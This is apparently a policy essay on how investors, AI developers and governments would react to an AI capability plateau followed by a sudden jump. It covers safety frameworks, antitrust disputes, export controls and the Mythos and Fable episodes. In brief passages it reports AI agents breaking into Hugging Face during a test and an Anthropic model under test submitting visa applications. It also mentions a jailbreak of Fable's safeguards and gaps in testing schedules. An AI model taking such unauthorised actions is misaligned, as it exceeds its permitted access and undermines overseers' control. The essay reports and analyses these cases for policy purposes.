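Meanwhile, investors rushed to buy into the companies they expected to win. In August 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital committed $10 billion to AI, manufacturing, defence and energy. *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and ‘reindustrialization’* (Dina, 2026) calls this the biggest bet in the firm's 54-year history. Sequoia believes artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, arrived in November 2025 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model and its coding agent. *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that the valuations of start-ups in seven of the firm's recent deals rose about 31-fold on average within a month.

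Sequoia was responding to the same threshold in coding that Simon Willison noticed that winter. Investors may well react more strongly to such thresholds than to changes in the general index, because customers pay for finished tasks.

Large investments can arrive long after a breakthrough. 虎嗅网 found that the median time between an AI company's funding rounds fell from 13 months to about 8 in 2025, more than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It attributes the drop to sovereign funds, cloud companies and chipmakers, which had begun to invest tens of billions of dollars at a time.

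A rush like this can leave less money for the next slump. Cahn writes that many venture funds spent their whole budgets in 2026 and may lack the money and the courage to buy when prices are low. Good companies might then fail along with weak ones. If investors use up their reserves in the rush after one jump, a plateau soon afterwards will do more harm than it would have a few years earlier.

### Whether prices forecast capability

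Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and AI capability is only one influence on those earnings. A textbook formula for a company whose profits grow at a steady rate separates some of the others:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose investors expect a company to make a profit of $10 billion next year, and expect that profit to grow by 4% a year after that. If they require a return of 8%, the company is worth $250 billion. If higher interest rates lead them to require 9%, it is worth $200 billion. Its value falls by 20%, slightly more than the Nasdaq lost in the autumn of 2026, even though investors' expectations about AI haven't changed. Interest rates were rising that year. The Bank of England reports that government bond yields had reached their highest levels in nearly two decades in several advanced economies, partly because of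 higher energy prices. It adds that AI companies' demand for capital may have helped push rates up.

More capable models also don't necessarily bring higher profits. If several companies develop equally good models, competition may pass most of the benefit to customers. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports the ECB's view that cheaper AI models could undermine the high earnings investors expect. Faster efficiency gains could therefore reduce the value of AI companies, as happened when investors learned of DeepSeek's costs.

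A fall in AI shares could thus reflect a plateau, unusually fast progress or a rise in interest rates. Prices also respond to momentum. Cahn recalls that in June 2026 people in Silicon Valley boasted about having bought shares in memory chipmakers early, and that by late November nobody would admit to having owned them. Their expectations of AI models in 2027 probably had little to do with this change.

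Chip rental prices and bond yields are more informative than a stock index. Rental prices show current demand for computing, and in November 2026 they moved in the opposite direction from share prices. Bond yields show how worried lenders are about repayment. Neither measures AI capability directly, and both would react to a plateau only once customers had noticed it. Test results are a better guide to whether AI has stalled, although the available scales have faults.

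Governments and AI companies still have reason to follow share prices, because prices can affect how fast AI improves. Investors are already turning down most new listings by companies that rent out AI chips, and Institutional Investor reports that borrowing has become more expensive even for Meta. If financing costs rose enough to freeze spending, capability would probably improve more slowly. The fall in share prices would then have helped cause a slowdown, even if the investors who sold had never expected one.

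## How AI companies and rival countries react

AI developers, expecting rapid progress, have signed many of the long contracts that worry lenders.

On 2 November 2026, shortly before listing its shares, Anthropic disclosed that it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). A further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments lies outside the total, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 47% more than in the second quarter. How heavy the next year's bill is depends almost entirely on whether that growth continues:

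| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue over four quarters | Share needed for the $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | 103% |
| 10% | $87 billion | 81% |
| 47% | $195 billion | 36% |

Anthropic must also pay its staff and buy any computing that these commitments don't cover. It had already returned to an operating loss, according to Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) puts the loss at $567 million and reports that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. The loss was only about 3% of revenue, but revenue was growing very fast that quarter. Short contracts do have an advantage in a plateau, because a company can let them lapse.

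The $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised by listing its shares would cover about 14 months of commitments at the first year's rate. After that, Anthropic would depend on customers or new investors. It could try to sublet computing capacity it didn't need, but in a plateau its competitors would probably have spare capacity too.

### How a company would behave in a plateau

No frontier developer has been through a field-wide plateau, so some of this is inference. A company with fixed computing bills would probably cut the costs it could still control, such as salaries, free use of its products and research with no early return.

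The evidence is better on selling products and trying other methods, because OpenAI did both while its pretraining had stalled. It turned to reinforcement learning and released models more often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling severe risks, explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models with less training than before. But OpenAI could afford to experiment because investors funded it generously. A company short of cash might assign the same researchers to whatever customers would buy that year.

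Companies already guard their ideas. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, and gave competition as one reason. Anthropic has recently become more careful even with its own employees. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), unredacted reports on the risks of its models used to go to all staff with regular clearance. Since July, Anthropic has only promised to share them with at least 200 employees, because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing. A plateau would probably make companies more secretive, since a new method is worth more when everyone's current models are equally good.

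The evidence on safety work is more ambiguous. The Decoder mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Faster testing isn't necessarily worse, and the reviews got shorter while capability was rising and competition was intense. This suggests that companies trim safety work because rivals are close, whether or not progress is slow.

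A plateau could narrow the gap between rivals and also reduce funding. Companies would then be tempted to save money by cutting safety measures. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference (running of models) it monitors. But a company that releases fewer new models has fewer to test, and its safety staff have longer to study each one.

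### Using, releasing or holding back a new model

After a jump, a company might first use the new model for its own research. Suppose it is four months ahead of its rivals and the model doubles the pace of its research. In three months of internal use it would make six months of progress while its rivals made three, so its lead would grow to seven months. It could keep selling its old model in the meantime. After a plateau, however, rivals might be selling models as good as the old one, and a company with spending commitments like Anthropic's couldn't easily let its customers leave, which gives it a reason to release the new model quickly.

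OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best recent example of how a company reacts when a dangerous skill improves abruptly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents other than Astra broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its framework. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

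On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model was Critical. It began the release two days later. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying users were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers. It conceded that this would also hold back some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic had earlier restricted access to its Claude Mythos model for similar reasons.

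OpenAI slowed down at considerable cost, though no law required it to. Even so, only 27 days passed between its first warning and the start of the release. Astra's general capability was at most about three months ahead of trend, so this was a modest test. A model several years ahead would be more dangerous, and also far more valuable to whoever released it first.

### Whether safety frameworks assume gradual progress

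METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' safety policies and found that nine state how often the company tests its models. A fixed interval between tests is safe only if models can't improve too much in that time.

Anthropic's early rules reflected this assumption. From October 2024 the company required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements, whichever came first. At 11-fold annual growth, the fourfold increase takes about seven months. The earlier version had set the post-training interval at three months, but Anthropic found that this made its teams test often at the expense of testing well. Anthropic had also intended to keep a safety buffer, so that a model that passed would not become dangerous before effective compute had grown sixfold.

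A new method that brought a hundredfold gain would exceed that buffer. The buffer was in doubt even under normal conditions. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish it, according to the company's published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

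The three largest developers now use different rules:

| Company | When it tests or reports | What it does at the most serious level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reports on risk every three to six months, and separately when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one is much riskier | Delays work if it is clearly in the lead, or if its safeguards are weaker than those of rivals who all have strong ones |
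| OpenAI | Tests before each major release, and during training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) | Tests before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again after important changes | Continues if it judges the remaining risk acceptable and its security adequate |

Testing before each release handles a sudden jump in capability fairly well, because the company examines the new model however long ago it tested the last one. But it leaves a gap while a model is still inside the company. OpenAI tests a model during training only if its forecasts give it reason to, and forecasts made during a plateau would give it little reason. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses much greater risks from automated research or from pursuing harmful goals of its own,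 it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and this rule does not require it to stop using the model in the meantime.

Google sets "alert thresholds" below each danger level, which should give warning before the next full assessment. It may test more often or move the thresholds if progress is too fast for its safety buffer. Suppose the danger level is 180 on a capability scale, tests are six months apart and models gain 14 points a year. An alert at 173 leaves room for six months of progress. If progress slowed to 2 points a year, a company that used the recent rate would move the alert to 179. A new method could then take a model from 178 to 192 before any alert. Google doesn't have to recalculate its buffer this way, but a long plateau would make the larger buffer look wasteful.

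A model could also pass two danger levels between tests. OpenAI requires strong security while developing a model at its "High" level, and further safeguards at "Critical". If a model went directly from below High to Critical, OpenAI would have trained it under security meant for something much less dangerous. Before anyone tested the model and found the danger, a thief might already have copied it, or it might have attacked the company's systems. Astra did not skip a level, because OpenAI had rated its predecessor High.

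OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the strictest as written, because it requires the company to stop development until it knows what safeguards it needs. In 2025, OpenAI expected to revise the framework containing this rule before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026, after the warning about Astra, it was still planning a revision. It had to work out many of the safeguards as it went along.

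The rules for AI that automates AI research fit a plateau followed by a jump especially poorly. One of OpenAI's two tests for the Critical level is that models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months, so a single leap would not count. Anthropic's threshold requires either AI that can replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress that plausibly comes from automated research. The new rate is compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, so a plateau would not make the test easier to meet.

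In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met if AI greatly speeds up research while overall progress stays constant or slows. It reasoned that the trend might then continue, because whatever was slowing progress would keep offsetting the help from AI. That is sensible if the obstacle is permanent. But if the obstacle is a missing method, AI could greatly speed up research throughout a plateau, yet the threshold would be reached only after the method was found.

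### The dispute over a coordinated slowdown

A company may also hold back less than it would like because it expects its rivals to carry on. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The company dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI may likewise relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, though it promises to remain more protective than that rival.

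The obvious remedy is for everyone to slow down together. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement in which they described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for companies to cooperate on a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly agreed the same day.

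Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued, arguing that rivals harm consumers when they agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, as OpenAI had done in August, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies themselves endanger safety.

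The lawsuit will depend largely on whether four public statements amount to an agreement. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, but it allows them to reach the same decision independently. The plaintiffs may also have trouble showing a loss, since Anthropic released a model with a record capability score two months later. Their argument about accountability is stronger, because if companies decide among themselves how fast to develop AI, the public can't easily tell a safety measure from a way to save money.

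Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them, through a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help most with sharing test results and security methods. An agreement to delay models is much closer to the conduct antitrust law exists to prevent, so companies would probably want firmer protection before making one.

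A plateau would make a slowdown easier to agree to, because nobody would give up much progress. It could also make the lawsuits worse. If models stopped improving soon after their makers had discussed slowing down, subscribers would have reason to suspect collusion, and the companies might have to reveal their research to prove that they had run out of ideas.

### How followers catch up

A slowdown among four American companies would not oblige anyone else to slow down. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that the strongest open-weight model in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

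Those two averages describe the gap differently. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. An older Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to how the models handle new work.

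If the leaders slowed to 2 points a year while followers kept gaining 14, the followers would close an 8-point gap in eight months. If the leaders only halved their pace, it would take about 14 months. Followers might slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' products and publications and would eventually meet the same limit. A plateau caused by a method reaching its ceiling would let everyone catch up, but one caused by a shortage of chips would favour the companies that already had the most.

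Something like this happened with GPT-4. SemiAnalysis scored models on tests from their own time, setting the best result in each period to 100. Meta's open model Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which had come out in May. OpenAI moved ahead again that December with the full version of o1. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1 within weeks, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then.

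The jump to reasoning models restored OpenAI's lead only briefly. DeepSeek could copy OpenAI's approach because the approach did not need enormous computing power and o1 had shown that it worked. A lead would last longer if the method depended on huge training runs, or if the company that discovered it kept it inside the company.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible. Customers pay for the best model even though open models are much cheaper for the tasks they can already do. In a plateau, new tasks would stop appearing, and cheap open models would take a growing share of the old ones. The leading companies would lose revenue just when they needed it to pay for the computing they had ordered.

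A plateau also makes it more likely that someone other than the current leader will make the next breakthrough. If ten equally capable groups are looking for a new method, the former leader is only one of them. It may have more chips to exploit the discovery, but a follower has less to lose by abandoning the old approach.

### Chip export controls and a better algorithm

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with several changes to the rules. The restrictions limit computing power and do nothing directly to limit ideas. Their effect after an algorithmic jump depends on who has the new method and how well it works at different scales. In this invented example, the leading country has ten times as many chips as the follower:

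| New method | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| 20-fold gain for both | 2,000 | 200 | 10 times |
| 20-fold gain for the follower only | 100 | 200 | Half |
| 60-fold for the leader, 20-fold for the follower | 6,000 | 200 | 30 times |

If both countries get the method, the controls keep the leader's relative advantage exactly the same. The last row describes a method that works better with more computing, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. With such a method, the controls would matter more after the jump than before it. The controls would fail to protect the lead only if the follower alone had the method, or if the method needed so little computing that extra chips made no difference.

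But suppose designing a dangerous weapon takes 150 units. The follower can't do it in the row without a new method, but it can in the other three. Controls that preserve a lead may still fail to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous ability.

DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the American export rules of the time. Efficient methods brought DeepSeek close to the frontier despite the weaker hardware. But chips still limit how many copies of a model a country can run, for example to look for weaknesses in software.

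Export controls would keep a rival country's computing costs high during a plateau for as long as its chips lagged behind, but a long plateau would also give it time to develop its own. At the present rate of improvement, a country restricted to four-year-old chips pays about five times as much for the same work. The controls are most useful if the breakthrough comes before the rival has developed its own chips, and if the leader learns of the new method no later than the rival does.

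### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account included a call to keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

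Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the US and Chinese leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks did not include that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

None of these statements limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel may be the most useful part after a jump. If one country's AI agents accidentally attacked systems in the other, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, a quick explanation could stop the other government from treating the attack as deliberate. The channel would be more useful if each side also agreed to report a sudden advance before its effects became visible. Both have reasons to refuse, because a warning would reveal to the rival that a better method existed,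 and DeepSeek needed little more than that to begin catching up with o1.

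## How governments react

Governments have less money at stake in the pace of AI progress than companies do. But politicians have to choose which problems to spend time on, and a plateau would make AI easy to put off.

### Why a plateau could breed complacency

If AI stopped improving, officials would see few new harms, and Leicht expects political support for regulation to shrink as a result. AI companies might also press governments to loosen safety rules, arguing that this would restart progress. People who had predicted fast-growing dangers would seem to have been wrong. Leicht compares them to the boy who cried wolf and expects distrust to spread from their forecasts to the policies they recommended, and then to anything new they propose.

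That distrust could outlast the plateau. The specialists who first notice a dangerous new method may well be the people whose earlier warnings did not come true.

Failed forecasts should reduce an adviser's credibility, since advocates would otherwise have an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose an official thinks an adviser is equally likely to be a reliable forecaster or an alarmist. A reliable forecaster's warnings come true on schedule 60% of the time, and an alarmist's 10%. After one failed warning, the chance that the adviser is reliable falls from 50% to 31%, and after two it falls to 16%. The official is right to listen less. But if a third warning comes true, the chance rises to 54%, because alarmists are rarely right. An official who had stopped listening after the second failure would miss that correct warning.

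Leicht accepts much of this, and advises people who warn about AI to hedge their predictions and say openly that a plateau is possible. The remaining disagreement is about how much else to distrust when a forecast proves wrong. A forecaster can be right that a danger will arrive but wrong about when. A delay also has little bearing on whether a government needs staff who can test models. The same standard should apply to people who forecast that there was nothing to worry about.

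### Washington after GPT-5

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 went badly. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* describes a broken router (the software that decides which model answers a question), tight usage limits and personality changes that users disliked. The name made things worse because people expected a new GPT number to mean a much bigger model, whereas GPT-5 was a refinement. Within about a week, many commentators had concluded that AI was approaching its limits.

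Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reports his argument that five American companies were competing closely, so no single AI had pulled far ahead of the others. He also said that open models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost, and that models still needed people to give them goals and context and to check their work. He added that the situation could change. In the same post, he called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*).

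Most of this argument was about competition, and that part has held up well, since several companies still trade the lead. But competition doesn't make a dangerous skill safer, and it means that several companies will soon have that skill.

The belief in a slowdown was wrong. GPT-5 fell exactly on the trend both in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, and on Epoch AI's index. The sceptics did have one good piece of evidence that usefulness was lagging behind the scores. METR had just published research showing that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because of poor formatting, quality or test coverage.

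Transformer warned that officials like Sacks might develop a false sense of security, and their next decisions seemed to confirm this. That same month President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In October, according to the law firm Jones Walker, Sacks accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" to win regulation that suited it. *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Trump signed an order in December to limit state regulation of AI. The administration also decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, according to a Lawfare podcast.

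### Ideology, China and the limits of the GPT-5 case

The Trump administration had set this course before GPT-5 came out, which makes complacency a weak explanation for it. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office, in January 2025. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that this ended a scheme under which the Commerce Department was to collect the results of companies' own attempts to make their models misbehave. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In June, the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July, two weeks before GPT-5 came out, Trump called for national rules to override state ones.

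AI was improving quickly during those months, so ideology explains the direction of policy better than belief in a plateau does. That belief at most made an existing policy easier to defend.

Competition with China helps explain the resistance to rules that would slow American companies, but it doesn't explain well the decision to sell chips to their Chinese rivals. Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Members of Congress from both parties criticized the August arrangement. Don Bacon, a Republican, said it was "not a good deal", and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, called it a "dangerous misuse of export controls".

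Industry also applied pressure. In the week when talk of a slowdown peaked, OpenAI wrote to California's governor suggesting that the state consider it compliant with state law because it had signed a European code of practice. A trade association asked the governor to oppose five AI bills. But companies also lobby during booms, and nothing suggests that either argued that looser rules would end a stall. California enacted a frontier AI safety law the following month anyway.

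So the GPT-5 episode is weak evidence that a plateau causes complacency. It also lasted only months, while a true plateau might last years. Better evidence that politicians respond to visible events came in April 2026, when one new model changed federal policy within weeks even though the president, his party's ideology and the rivalry with China had not changed.

### The reversal over Claude Mythos

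In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave about 50 companies access to the model but did not release it to the public. When Anthropic proposed raising the number to 120, the White House objected. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials worried about security and also that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve government customers as well, though Anthropic denied the shortage.

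The government had no legal basis for its objection. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it, but that relations were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Federal policy was also inconsistent. Some officials were removing Anthropic's models from government while others were helping agencies to get Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products.

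By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos' capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, and this added to the urgency. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's centre test their models. The White House began to consider government review of new models before release, an idea its officials had mocked when Biden pursued it.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks, who had left the adviser's job, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that "we're leading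 China" and that the order might get in the way.

He signed a revised version on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that it cut the government's early access to models from 90 days to about a month. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the procedure:

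1. The NSA's director decides how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", using a classified test.
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. According to a separate Just Security essay, the 30 days run until release to trusted partners, and there is no date for public release. If companies joined the scheme, the government's influence over who could use a model might therefore last much longer than a month.

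Three days later Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also requires them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off an AI system that American forces depend on.

### Two models withdrawn for 18 days

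On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users and Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals.

Export controls can apply inside the United States as well as at the border, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. The directive covered foreigners in the country, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for everybody rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

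The government believed that someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get round its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups, for thousands of hours in total. It said nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, and described the problem as narrow and no worse than the weaknesses of models already on sale.

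Both accounts could be accurate, since even a narrow jailbreak might unlock one dangerous skill. Outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but when the government partly restored access on 26 June, its letter cited "significant progress" against risks it did not specify, as the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, complains. Members of the House of Representatives from both parties had already asked for the directive's legal justification, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026).

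The partial clearance let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls, ending a standoff that Cybersecurity News (2026) puts at 18 days. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic offered to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to work on the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The scale was arguably the most useful result, because the dispute had been about how serious one jailbreak was.

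### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). That month the administration also turned to pledges by the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. Trump wanted "tremendous self-regulation", and the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "consequences" for companies that fell short. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the accord.

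On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the SI Force, to oversee federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the head of the Federal Trade Commission is among the vice-chairs. It first told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it at once. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces this order to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman.

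The SI Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models themselves. The president's council of science advisers, which Sacks joined after leaving his White House job, will conduct the study.

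The September accord set no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

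The companies' commitment to hire an auditor is modest. It is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audit, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and meet the hiring deadline even if the auditor took a year to report. Like AI auditors, financial auditors are paid by the companies they examine, but accounting law specifies what they must check and makes them liable for serious failures. Much of that will have to be worked out for AI auditors as they do the work.

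The government's own AI testers may not be independent enough. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre to report informally to a White House office. Closer contact could get test results to decision-makers faster, but it could also make it harder for testers to deliver results the White House doesn't want.

### What the government lacked

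| | When Mythos appeared | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | No specific power to stop a release | Voluntary pledges, with export controls still available |
| Thresholds | None | The June order calls for a classified test of hacking ability |
| Expert staff | A testing centre that might struggle to review every model | The same centre, plus auditors whom the companies hire |
| Procedure | Requests and phone calls, case by case | Reporting of rogue behaviour and dated pledges, but no deadline for audits |

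The government was short of staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six frontier models. If each had needed a 90-day review, the Commerce Department's centre would have had about six reviews under way at any time. With 30-day reviews it would have had two, but only a third as long to study each model. Recruitment elsewhere was also slow. The June order told officials to hire cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, which had taken on ten people in about six months, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service points out that the order also provided no new money.

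More testers alone would not have prevented the June crisis. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards before it came out, and the Commerce Department still acted three days after the release. Nobody had agreed in advance how bad a jailbreak had to be before the government stepped in, or what it should then do. Biden's reporting scheme would have brought in more information if it had survived, but it would not have answered those questions.

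Export law let officials act quickly, but it was a poor substitute for a purpose-built power. It controls who receives a technology, whereas the reported danger was that users of any nationality could get around Fable's safeguards. Taken literally, the directive would have barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using the model but not American criminals.

### What improvisation cost

Anthropic lost the use of its best products for two and a half weeks, soon after filing to list its shares. Bove mentions that investors might worry about the government switching off Anthropic's models again. The lasting financial damage seems small, since Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast and investors still bought its shares in November.

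Customers had no warning of the disruption, and it left them with a compliance problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises that a business with a controlled model in its software may have to stop foreign employees, contractors and affiliates from accessing it, even indirectly. An automated system that forwards a question to the model could break the rules. The same problem would arise with any later model the government decided to control.

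Allied governments had more reason to feel betrayed. Several were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security, and the directive cut them off. A week earlier, Trump had insisted in a memorandum that no supplier should be able to do this to the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Washington restored access quickly, but a foreign ministry choosing an AI supplier now has to consider that access could be cut off again. Some may prefer a less capable open model that nobody can withdraw.

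After a long plateau, an order like this would do more harm. Hospitals, banks and ministries would have had years to build AI into their work, and many would have no staff left who remembered how to work without it.

### The case for waiting for clear evidence

Defenders of the administration's approach can argue that it avoided years of unnecessary rules and then acted within two months of a real danger. Rules based on early forecasts might have targeted the wrong risk, and governments seldom repeal rules.

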